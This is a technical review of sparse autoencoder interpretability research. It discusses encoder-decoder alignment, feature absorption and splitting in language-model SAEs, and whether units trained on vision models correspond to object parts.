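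In Llama 3.1 8B, units in the early layers often pass when Liu and Deng use the encoder vector but almost never when they use the decoder vector. This reverses in later layers, and more than half the units in the last layer pass when the decoder vector is used. Llama uses separate matrices to embed tokens and to predict them, whereas Gemma uses one matrix for both. A Llama unit can therefore be easy to interpret from one of its vectors and hard to interpret from the other, even when the cosine between them is low.

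The Gemma results also provide some evidence against inferring interpretability from alignment. The early layers of Gemma 2 9B have the least aligned units, with a mean cosine of about 0.55, but a high share of those units are semantic. Alignment is generally higher in the middle layers, but fewer units there pass the test. This comparison is between layers, so the better-aligned units within each layer could still be more interpretable. Early layers may also have an advantage in this test because their activations are still close to the token embeddings.

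Liu and Deng checked the decoder results by removing units from the model. They matched each semantic unit with a non-semantic unit from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. In each of 16 layers across the two models, removing the semantic unit had the larger effect on its top token in 88–100% of the pairs. The median change in the token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.13 or less for the non-semantic unit. Removing a unit takes away what its decoder vector adds, so this can't test whether the encoder vector detects the right inputs.

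A unit can also have a clear effect on the model without promoting recognisable tokens. Liu and Deng looked for units that could focus an attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the text, on a few targets in the next layer. By their criterion, 54% of the units for Gemma 2 9B could do this in at least one head. Removing such units changed the head's attention far more than removing matched units did, with a median ratio of at least 43 in every layer tested.

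### A correct decoder vector and a silent unit

A unit may not respond to a true feature even if its decoder vector matches that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the ten least important. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 units on the compressed activations. One SAE had four active units per input, and a deliberately poor one had 13.

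For each of the 22 features, Bal found the unit whose decoder vector had the highest absolute cosine similarity with the feature's true direction. Bal then gave the network inputs containing only that feature and set the matched unit's activation to zero. Ablation specificity is the resulting drop in the feature's own output divided by the average change in the other outputs. A high value means the unit affects its feature and little else. If the unit was already inactive, zeroing it changes nothing and the specificity is zero.

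Bal later repeated the experiment with a more reproducible training procedure:

| Run | Active units | Features matched at 0.90 or above | Matched units that never activated | Correlation of cosine with log specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | All 22 | 2 of 22 | 0.66, both SAEs together |
| First | 13 | About 11% | 17 of 22 | 0.66, both SAEs together |
| Repeat | 4 | All 22 | 2 of 22 | 0.86 |
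| Repeat | 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 of 18 | 0.47 |

Better matches usually had more specific effects (correlation 0.66), but there were large exceptions. The figures from the repeat exclude units that never activated, so they leave out the matches that failed completely.

According to the paper's abstract, the rate of silent units was as high as 77% among features that passed the 0.90 threshold. But that figure is 17 silent units out of all 22 matches, most of which fell below the threshold. Among matches above it, the rate in the repeat was 9% for the better SAE and 17% for the poorer one. The poorer SAE also matched far more features in the repeat than in the first run, so the degree of failure was hardly the same in both.

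The most surprising cases are units that had a cosine above 0.999 with a feature but never activated on it. This happened because the toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one unit for each pair. Since activations can't be negative, each of these units activated on only one of its two features. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the unit as an almost perfect match for both. With the sign included, the cosine for the second feature would be close to −1, and nobody would expect the unit to detect that feature.

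Forcing such a unit to a negative activation did produce the second feature, with very little effect on the others. So its decoder vector was useful for changing the network's output, even though the unit couldn't be used to monitor that feature. Anyone who claims that a unit represents something should say which of these uses the unit has passed a test for.

Bal's cosines compare a decoder vector with a true feature, so the correlation of 0.66 does not directly measure the angle between encoder and decoder. The units shared by opposite features probably have small encoder-decoder angles, because they detect and reconstruct one of the two features very well, so checking that angle would not have flagged them.

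The test can also miss absorption. It presents each feature alone, and a general unit with a hole still responds correctly then.

Bal also ran a small version of the test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, an older language model. The model has no known true features, so Bal estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts from eight sentences that expressed it and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a matching unit with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those units never activated on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate.

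One unit was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The unit might respond to something these subjects share, or the directions estimated for the concepts might all contain the same component, unrelated to the subjects themselves. Bal's data are consistent with both explanations.

### Alignment and interpretability scores

The closest study to a direct test is by Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, who compared the alignment of individual units with their automated interpretability scores. Their measure of alignment is the inner product of the two vectors. For a unit with encoder vector e, decoder vector d and angle θ between them, it is

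e · d = ‖e‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

Brzozowski and Chung prefer the inner product of the encoder vector e and the decoder vector d to their cosine because doubling one vector and halving the other changes neither the inner product nor the reconstruction. They also give a simple reason to expect an inner product of 1. If an SAE with one unit and no biases reconstructs an input x perfectly, then x = αd, where α is the unit's activation. Since the activation is also e · x = α(e · d), e · d must be 1.

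The inner product measures whether a unit responds correctly to its own contribution. If we add εd to the input of an active ReLU unit, for some small ε, its activation rises by ε when the inner product is 1 and doesn't change when the inner product is 0.

But an inner product of 1 can occur at any angle below 90 degrees, because a longer encoder vector can make up for a smaller cosine. The rain unit that ignores the sprinkler has an inner product of 1 and an angle of 37 degrees. Both units in the absorption example also have an inner product of 1, with an angle of 45 degrees, so the inner product can't distinguish a good detector from absorption either.

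In public SAEs for three language models, Brzozowski and Chung found that the inner products formed two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. In ReLU SAEs, a unit's score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely its decoder vector matched one in a larger SAE, and 0.32 with its automated interpretability score.

A correlation of 0.32 means that alignment accounts for about 10% of the variation in interpretability scores. Alignment may be useful for screening out the worst units, but it is a poor basis for judging any particular one. Brzozowski and Chung also report no controls for how often units are active, which layer they come from or how training was initialized.

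Firing rate is a possible confound. In Nanda's SAE, about 60% of the units were active on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens, and those he looked at were not interpretable. The rare units' encoder vectors nearly all pointed in the same direction, while their decoder vectors pointed in many different ones. A commenter on Nanda's post found that the inner products between the encoder and decoder vectors of rare units spread widely around zero, whereas those of frequent units clustered near 1.

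The commenter suggested that the rare units were slowly dying. The sparsity penalty would push all their encoder vectors towards whatever direction activates them least, while the reconstruction error would only push their decoder vectors to add less error. There is no reason for those two pressures to produce similar vectors. If this is right, a low inner product partly identifies units that never learned a feature.

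Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of an SAE's units are rare, with inner products averaging 0 and interpretability scores averaging 0.10. For the other units, the inner products average 1 and the scores average 0.35. Within each group, the two measures are unrelated, with standard deviations of 0.2 for the inner products and 0.25 for the scores. The correlation over all the units is still 0.33, almost the same as the one Brzozowski and Chung found. We could infer from it that frequent units are more interpretable on average than rare ones, but we couldn't use it to predict which frequent units are the most interpretable.

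Brzozowski and Chung also trained SAEs in which every unit's inner product had to equal 1. These SAEs had almost no dead units, usually reconstructed activations better, and learned more consistent dictionaries across random seeds. In a test of removing unwanted associations, such as a profession classifier's reliance on gender, the constraint helped on Pythia 160M at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it helped when more than about 110 units were active, and ordinary training was slightly better otherwise.

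These are practical reasons to use the constraint. But the comparison doesn't include automated interpretability scores for SAEs trained with and without it, so it doesn't show whether raising the inner product makes units more interpretable. The inner product also can't rank units once it equals 1 for all of them.

In the same study, tying the weights completely, which forces the angle to zero, reduced the number of dead units but worsened reconstruction on both models. Fixing the inner product avoids this loss in reconstruction. The experiment doesn't show whether tying reduced absorption.

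### How to test the angle directly

No one seems to have studied the angle itself unit by unit with these controls yet. Such a study would take fairly few resources, since about 780 units give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1 at the 5% significance level. Researchers could sample 1,000 units from each of several layers, measure their angles, and have a language model describe and score the units without seeing the weights.

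The interpretability score would also need to include inputs that fit a unit's description but don't activate the unit, such as "short" for a "starts with S" unit. A score based mainly on the passages that activate a unit most strongly would miss the cases where absorption keeps the unit from activating.

The study could control for firing rate with a method that Zhang and Wang used to test whether dominant units are less interpretable. They ranked the live units in each SAE by how often they were active, then paired units from the two comparison groups if their ranks differed by at most ten percentile points. This reduced the difference in firing rate between the groups from 0.72 to 0.08 standard deviations and kept about 70% of the possible pairs. The new study would pair small-angle units with large-angle units. Pairing them within a single layer would also prevent differences between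 layers from creating a correlation.

To test the effect of initialisation, researchers could train each SAE twice, starting once with matching encoder and decoder vectors and once with independent random ones, while keeping everything else the same. If small angles went with high scores only in the first case, the small angles might just be left over from initialisation. Repeating the analysis on whitened activations would show whether the result depends on how the input is scaled.

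The study should also record how closely each decoder vector matches its nearest neighbour. If the shortcut is sound, units with smaller angles should score higher than other units with similar firing rates and similarly close neighbours. If large angles mostly reflect useful corrections for interference, units with large angles should have closer neighbours but not lower scores. If large angles mostly reflect absorption, these units should miss more real examples, especially when a more specific unit is active.

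None of these outcomes would establish that the aligned units are parts, which would take the separate tests of recurrence and addition.

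## Do units trained on vision models correspond to object parts?

SAEs trained on vision models have units that activate most strongly on landing gear, dog snouts and blue feathers. It is less clear whether these units correspond to object parts, because many respond to only one kind of object or depend on the rest of the image. Their decoder vectors can't be viewed as pictures, but their activations have locations in the image, so researchers can compare them with what appears there.

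### From patches to maps

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each one. The version of DINOv2 that Mencattini and colleagues studied divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid, so every layer produces 256 patch activations of 768 numbers each. It also has a class token, an extra position that gathers information about the whole image. Convolutional networks also have a grid. For example, the last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny has a 7 × 7 grid with 768 numbers per position.

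Researchers train an SAE on these activations, treating each patch as a separate input. To see where a unit is active in a new image, they encode every patch and place the unit's activations at the patches' positions on the grid. This gives a coarse map of the image.

Other studies train the SAE on a single activation per image, either the class token or an average over the patches. Their units have no activation maps, so the results show which images activate a unit but not which part of the image it covers.

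### Units that look like parts

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs with 24,576 units on patch activations from CLIP and DINOv2. A user can select patches of an image to see which units are most active there and which other images activate those units. Selecting the wing of a blue jay revealed a CLIP unit for blue feathers. When they reduced this unit's activation, a bird classifier changed its prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers. When they suppressed a DINOv2 unit for sand on every patch of a beach scene, a model that labels each region of the image labeled the sand "earth" or "water", and its other labels hardly changed.

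In both tests, Stevens and colleagues added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations, so only the edited unit differed. This is good evidence that the two decoder vectors have the expected effects. But the two units are chosen examples, and Stevens and colleagues did not count how many others would pass the same tests. Neither unit quite corresponds to a part, since sand is a material and blue is a property that many parts can have.

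The underlying model also affects which units an SAE can find. CLIP was trained on captioned images. Its SAE had a unit for Brazil that was active on the flag and on views of Rio de Janeiro, and a unit for crashes that was active on photographs and cartoons of them. In the SAE for DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, the unit closest to "Brazil" was most active on lamps.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for parts more directly. He trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny network to recognise 70 families of aircraft, which it did with 92.2% accuracy, and then trained an SAE with 8,192 units on its last stage. From the 100 units with the strongest peaks, he picked eight that were easy to interpret and looked at the 50 patches that activated each one most:

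| Main pattern | Most common family | Share of the top 50 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | A330 | 36% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1 | 78% |
| Windows on airliners | Boeing 737 | 78% |
| Windows on business jets | Gulfstream | 90% |
| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82 | 98% |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737 | 100% |
| Rear landing-gear strut | Dash 8 | 100% |
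| Areas near the wing and engine | Boeing 747 | 100% |

A part-like unit should respond to the same part on different kinds of aircraft, and only the unit for fairings clearly does. The SAE has one landing-gear unit for the 737 and another for the Dash 8, and it has separate units for the windows of airliners and business jets. These units seem to represent a part and a category together, such as "landing gear of a 737". That would make sense in the last stage of a network trained to tell aircraft families apart.

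The shares may exaggerate this, because a unit's weaker activations could be spread over more families. The test set also averaged only about 14 images per family, so 50 patches from one family probably include several from the same photograph. Even within a family, the units weren't specific to one part. The 737 landing-gear unit, for instance, was sometimes active on the engines.

Sharma then tested whether the classifier uses what these units detect. He either blurred the image where a unit peaked or set the unit's activation to zero, and measured how much the score for the correct family fell:

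| Change | Drop in score | Drop for random control | Predictions changed (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the unit's top patch | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.5% (0.5%) |
| Blur the 3 × 3 area around it | 4.50 | 1.07 | 22.0% (4.5%) |
| Suppress the unit at its top patch | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% (0%) |
| Suppress the unit everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% (0%) |

Blurring an area removes everything in it, including whatever other units detect there, and nine of the 49 positions make up almost a fifth of the image. The random areas may also have contained less of the aircraft. So the first two rows show that the units peak in places that affect the classifier's output. The effects in the last two rows, which test the units themselves, are tiny.

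Sharma's explanation is that the classifier spreads its evidence over many units and places. His SAE may have contributed to this spread. It explained 99.8% of the variance in the activations, which suggests that many units are active on each patch and each adds little.

### How uniform are a unit's top images?

If a unit stands for one thing, the images that activate it most should have something in common. To measure this, Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score, the average similarity between the images that activate a unit, with more weight on those that activate it strongly. In SAEs with one activation per image, their units scored roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

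In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) calculated the same score for SAEs trained on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The averages ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106, far below those of Pach and colleagues.

This doesn't necessarily mean that patch units are harder to interpret. The score compares whole images, so a wheel unit would score badly if it were active on cars, bicycles and aircraft, even though a part-based unit should be active on all three. Chiaburu and colleagues tested three SAE designs with three vision models and three image collections, one of which contained only birds. Consistent with this explanation, the score for every combination of design and model was highest on the bird collection, where whole images resemble one another most.

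They also adapted the automated interpretability score to images, by dividing each image into a 4 × 4 grid and giving the language model a written caption for every cell. Averaged over the models and image collections, the two scores compare as follows:

| SAE design | Units active per patch | Monosemanticity score | Automated interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
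| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Matching pursuit ranks last on one score and first on the other. The ReLU SAE is barely sparse, with half of its units active on every patch, so we can learn little from its scores about SAEs as people normally use them.

The automated score is better suited to parts because it depends on where in the image a unit is active. But each grid cell is 56 pixels wide, enough to hold a bird's whole head. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score against people's predictions for 14 images and found a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The check covered only two units, one for branches and one for water.

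### Parts or whole objects?

The most direct test would compare each unit's map with hand-drawn part masks. PartImageNet and Pascal-Part provide these, but scores for SAE units on them are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from image labels and from methods other than SAEs.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched units to labels from two image collections, CUB and COCO. CUB has 312 attributes for the colour, shape and pattern of bird parts such as the belly and breast. COCO shows everyday scenes and labels whole objects such as cars and umbrellas. For each label, they chose up to three units that together were active on the right images. The matches were clearly better for objects than for bird attributes.

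That is weak evidence that units tend to represent whole objects rather than parts. COCO has fewer labels, and they differ more from one another. Klotz and colleagues also trained on one activation per image, which has to represent a belly along with everything else in the picture. Their way of combining units makes parts even harder to detect, because it counts a label as detected if any of the chosen units is active. This works when several units cover different cases of one concept, such as striped bellies in different species. But if one unit detects stripes and another detects bellies, detecting a striped belly requires both to be active, and the method can't express that.

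They also built pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. For example, an image-editing model changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted and kept the rest of the bird, its pose and the background the same. The units matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "solid" should switch off.

For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the units' match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 units, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. This may be because larger dictionaries have room for units that represent a whole species. Such a unit would match the label "spotted breast" well if that species always has one, but it might not respond when an edit changes only the breast.

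Network Dissection, an older method, gives each unit or direction the label whose masks overlap best with its activation map. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applied it to directions learned in Inception-v3, a convolutional network. The paper's own method, which is not an SAE, found 763 directions that matched objects and 16 that matched parts. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Lee and Seung had used to learn parts of faces, found 325 object directions and 14 part directions.

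Principal components analysis found 58 units for objects and 60 for parts, but those 60 shared only two part labels. These counts favour whole objects, but they also depend on how many object and part labels are available, and small parts are hard to match on a coarse grid.

Vision models contain information about object parts, and an SAE could find it. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) grouped the pixels of PartImageNet photographs into 50 clusters using features from different models, then measured how much information the clusters give about the labelled parts. The scores were 55.1% for DINOv2, 33.2% for CLIP and 17.2% for SAM, a model trained to outline objects.

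DINOv2 and CLIP scored almost the same, 73.3% and 72.9%, on another measure, which is based on whether pairs of pixels from the same part end up in the same cluster. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) found a similar disagreement between the measures on one version of PartImageNet, where grouping coherent regions instead of single patches improved the pairwise measure but slightly worsened the other.

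### One concept, several units

Activation maps also show the fragmentation described earlier, in which an SAE splits one concept, such as a lawn, among several units. The loss treats each patch separately, so minimising it amounts to assuming that the units active in one patch are independent of those active in the others. Mencattini and colleagues show that this is a bad assumption for DINOv2. A patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image, and nearby patches are more alike than distant ones in every layer.

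Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the activations of each patch i into two lists, zᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ. The list sᵢ is for content that the patch shares with its neighbours, such as grass, and rᵢ is for local details, such as an edge or a small object. For the shared part, the loss gains the penalty

(μ/2) × the sum of ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbouring patches

where μ sets its strength. Take a row of four lawn patches, and suppose that units A and B reconstruct grass equally well. An ordinary SAE has the same loss whether A is active on all four patches or A and B take turns. With the new penalty, using A throughout costs nothing. If the two units take turns with activations of 1, each of the three neighbouring pairs contributes 2, so the penalty is 3μ.

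The penalty on the local part has the opposite effect:

(μ/2) × (κ × the sum of ‖rᵢ‖² − the sum of ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² over neighbouring pairs)

The constant κ is just large enough to keep the expression from becoming negative. For a row of four patches, it is about 3.41. If A is active throughout, the bracket is 4κ, or 13.7. If the units alternate from patch to patch, it is 4κ − 6, or 7.7. The penalty is therefore lower when the lawn goes in s and sudden changes go in r.

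The encoder is divided the same way. It predicts a patch's shared activations from the 12 patches around it, without using the patch itself. It then subtracts what these activations reconstruct, and a second encoder accounts for the rest.

The synthetic test used 256 known concepts on a 16 × 16 grid. Mencattini and colleagues trained 300 matched pairs of SAEs for each of four designs. In every TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU pair, Spatial-SAE was better at detecting where each concept was present. It was also better in 85% of the ReLU pairs. The 288 improvements out of 300 appear to be the average over the four designs.

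These results overstate the effect of the spatial penalty, because Spatial-SAE received the shared and local content as two separate inputs, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a follow-up with 159 settings, an SAE with the separate inputs but no spatial penalty outperformed the ordinary SAE in 98% of settings. Adding a weak penalty improved the results further in 91% of settings, and adding a strong penalty did so in 79%.

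Nobody can separate the two kinds of content in real activations beforehand, so the encoder has to estimate them. Mencattini and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2 activations for ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled every pixel. Each SAE had 3,072 units, with about 16 active per patch. For each class, they took the unit whose map best matched the masks and expressed its score as a percentage of a linear classifier's score on the same activations.

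| Design | Match with masks, ordinary SAE | Match, Spatial-SAE | Variance explained, ordinary SAE | Variance explained, Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2% | 41.4% |

The match improved by about five to eight points, and a language model that was not told which SAE produced each map also rated Spatial-SAE's maps higher for every design. But Spatial-SAE's reconstruction is much worse. With TopK, it explains a quarter less variance than the ordinary SAE.

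An ordinary SAE can't get the same benefit just by reconstructing less. When Mencattini and colleagues halved the number of active units in the ordinary TopK SAE, it explained only 61.1% of the variance, yet its match with the masks barely rose, from 57.5 to 58.0.

Most of the lost variance is in fine detail. Ordinary TopK explained 11 points more of the variance in patterns that change slowly across the image, and 37 points more in patterns that change from one patch to the next. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts rarely appear in the fine patterns. That is plausible for large regions such as lawns and ceilings, but a small part such as a beak or a wheel may cover only one or two patches.

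The ADE20K test can't show whether units correspond to object parts because its masks outline whole objects and regions. Suppose a bird covers ten patches and a wing unit is active on exactly three of them. Against the "bird" mask, this unit has 100% precision but only 30% recall, so its F1 score is 0.46. A unit active on a random third of the bird would score about the same. Whole-object masks therefore can't distinguish a good division into parts from arbitrary fragmentation, and a method that improves the score might be merging parts into wholes.

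### Where a unit is active and what activates it

A more basic objection to identifying parts from an activation map is that every attention layer in a vision transformer mixes information between patches, so the activation of one patch reflects much of the image. A unit can therefore be active on a small area because of something elsewhere in the image.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows that the patch where a unit activates most strongly can be misleading about what the unit represents. In an SAE trained on CLIP, one unit, which the paper calls "Despair", peaked on a patch of empty floor in a picture of spilled pills. Tracing the activation back through the SAE encoder and the transformer to measure each patch's contribution attributed it to the pills. Another unit could be mistaken for an open-mouth detector, but it also depended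 on the eyes and nose and turned out to represent a roaring face.

To check these explanations, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches of the original one by one. Adding patches in order of credit restored the unit's activation much faster than adding them in order of how active the unit was on each. The credit map did slightly better even for units that were active in the right place. However, the test relies on mostly blank images, which were probably rare in CLIP's training data.

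They also looked through the first 100 units in each layer by hand and counted those whose peaks were in a different place from their causes. There were few before layer 9, and the share was highest in layer 22, at about 14%. With 100 units, the true share could be between about 8% and 22%, and the judgement is subjective. So most units are active roughly where their cause is. But the count doesn't include units like the roaring face, whose peak may be on the mouth while the cause is the whole face.

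Sharma's blurring experiment shows that this can matter a lot in a convolutional network too. Blurring only the patch where a unit peaked lowered its activation by 0.31 on average, while blurring the 3 × 3 area lowered it by 1.58. Blurring a 3 × 3 area chosen at random elsewhere lowered it by 0.29, although some of those areas will have overlapped the peak. Most of what activates these units therefore lies outside their top patch, so a unit that peaks on a 737's landing gear may depend on much of the rest of the plane.

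Changing the input answers this objection, either by adding patches in order of the credit assigned to each or by editing only one attribute. Suppressing a unit, as Stevens and colleagues did, tests only the decoder vector, so it leaves the objection unanswered.

### Early and late layers

One would expect early layers to have units for edges and curves, middle layers units for parts, and late layers units for whole objects. There is better evidence for the early and late layers than for the middle ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found units for curves in the early layers of a convolutional network, including some for orientations that no single neuron had seemed to detect.

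Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 units on each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They compared the units with the category tree of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each unit, they found the smallest category containing every class that activates the unit, then calculated the unit's coverage, which is the fraction of that category's classes that activate it. A unit that is active on every whale class and no other class has a coverage of 1.

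In layer 24, most units were active either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. The best exception was active on seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, a coverage of 0.119. By layer 36, coverage was 1 for 90 of the units active on more than one class, including units for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

These results show that broad categories become clearer in later layers, but not that these categories replace parts. Olson and colleagues used only the class token, which summarises the whole image and held almost no information in the early layers. Units for fins or sails could have been present in the patch activations at every layer.

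Studies of late patch activations do find units that correspond to object parts. Hindupur and colleagues' units for fish fins and dog snouts came from DINOv2, and Sharma's aircraft units came from the last stage of his network. Deeper units seem to depend on more besides the part itself. Han and colleagues found more units with distant causes in later layers, and most of Sharma's part units responded mainly to one family of aircraft. A late unit may still be most active on the landing gear, but it can also depend on which aircraft the gear belongs to.

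## Do units trained on language models behave like parts?

The properties that a word shares with other words can serve as its parts. "Snakes" starts with S, is plural and names an animal, and each of these properties also occurs in words that lack the other two. A unit for "starts with S" would be part-like if it were active on every word that starts with S, alongside units for the word's other properties. A unit that is active only on "short" represents a whole word.

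First letters are a convenient test because it is clear which words start with S, so researchers can count the ones a unit misses. Knowing first letters is also useful to a language model because people can ask it to spell.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues, whose toy model of absorption appeared earlier, also looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 units. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on these activations and found the SAE unit whose encoder vector was most similar to the classifier's direction.

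Each letter usually had one or two clear candidate units, but none of the SAEs matched the linear classifiers. In SAEs with few active units, the letter units were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. SAEs with many active units had the opposite problem. The best balance was at about 25 to 50 active units per token in the first half of the model, and 50 to 100 in the second half.

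Unit 6510 in one layer 3 SAE looks like a good detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though the linear classifier gets that word right and the model can spell it. Unit 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

The decoder vector of unit 1085, the unit for "short", has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of the figure for unit 6510. But unit 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Removing its contribution greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S direction from the unit's decoder vector, removing the rest of its contribution had no significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the unit's "starts with S" component.

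In the toy model, absorption created an angle of 45 degrees between a unit's encoder and decoder vectors. A component of 0.12 would turn the decoder vector by only about 7 degrees. Someone measuring angles to find absorption could easily miss a component this small, although it determines how the model spells the word.

### How common is absorption?

Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate for each letter in four steps:

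1. Find the units that detect the letter. This is usually one unit, but they add another whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the linear classifier gets right but on which none of these units is active.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active unit would lower the model's score for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one unit has a much larger effect than any other and its decoder vector points slightly towards the letter's direction (a cosine above 0.025).

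The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the linear classifier gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, as their theory predicts, and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out words on which the letter unit is weakly active, as in partial absorption, and words for which several units share the letter's direction. The metric also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing units at the original word has little effect.

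*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure that can detect partial absorption by comparing how much of the letter's direction comes from the letter units with how much comes from other units. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts in GPT-2.

A low absorption rate can be misleading, because an SAE that barely represents first letters could have one too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. But in ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active units, the best units for a letter were active on only 9–70% of the words starting with that letter, and no other unit had absorbed the rest. *Tree SAE* (2026) partly guards against this problem by counting a unit as representing a letter only if its F1 score is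 above 0.4.

First letters may also be close to a worst case for absorption, because "short" always starts with S, whereas a shovel may or may not be yellow. We therefore can't infer from absorption rates for first letters how often SAEs absorb properties less closely tied to particular words.

### Splitting and stitching

In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one general unit with several specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one unit for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". This split is fairly harmless because both units are easy to identify and together they cover the letter. Splitting is a bigger problem for part-likeness when it continues until each unit represents a single word.

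*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) gives an example from GPT-2 small. An SAE with 768 units has one unit for weekdays, and an SAE with 49,152 units has a separate unit for each day. The decoder vector of the weekday unit is close to the average of the decoder vectors for the individual days. We can't infer from this that the model has a separate weekday feature. If the model had only seven similar day features, a small SAE with room for only one weekday unit would still learn something close to their average.

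To find out how much of a wider SAE consists of such splits, Bussmann and Leask added units from an SAE with 1,536 units to the one with 768, one at a time. This is called stitching. If the added unit contains new information, the reconstruction error should fall. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the error should rise, because both SAEs' units now add the same thing and nothing in a one-pass encoder makes either of them give way. They grouped the units by the highest cosine between their decoder vector and any decoder vector in the smaller SAE:

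| Closest match in the smaller SAE | Units | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.7 or less ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Cosine above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One novel unit, which has no close equivalent in the smaller SAE, is active on the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 novel units reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. Bussmann and Leask put the usual share of novel units at about 35%, although it is 43% for this pair.

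The two groups overlap in how they affect the error. Bussmann and Leask chose the threshold of 0.7 because that is roughly where units switch from mostly lowering the error to mostly raising it, so some of the separation comes from that choice. Even so, about a third of the "reconstruction" units lowered the error.

The novel units show that the smaller SAE is incomplete. Very large SAEs also leave out a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of its 16-million-unit SAE makes GPT-4 predict text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This was the best result Bushnaq knew of.

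Leask and colleagues also swapped groups of similar units between the SAEs, which on average left fewer units active. Some units in the larger SAE were similar to several units in the smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAE had merged features into composites like "blue square" as well as splitting them. If it had only split units, each resulting unit should be similar to just one unit in the smaller SAE.

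### Breaking units into smaller ones

The second-level SAE that decomposed "Einstein" was a test of this idea. Leask and colleagues trained it on the 49,152 decoder vectors of an SAE for GPT-2 small. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder vector. These reconstructions explained 55% of the variance. If the decoder vectors and the second-level units had random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space, the best four units would explain only about 5%. The decoder vectors share many components, but a large part of each one remains unexplained.

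Leask and colleagues tested whether the components make sense by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the second-level units that made up an SAE unit's decoder vector. The model had to pick out that SAE unit from five descriptions, and was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong answers were random units, so recognising the general subject would often have been enough. The test shows that the second-level units are related to the SAE unit, but not that they are the right way to divide it into parts.

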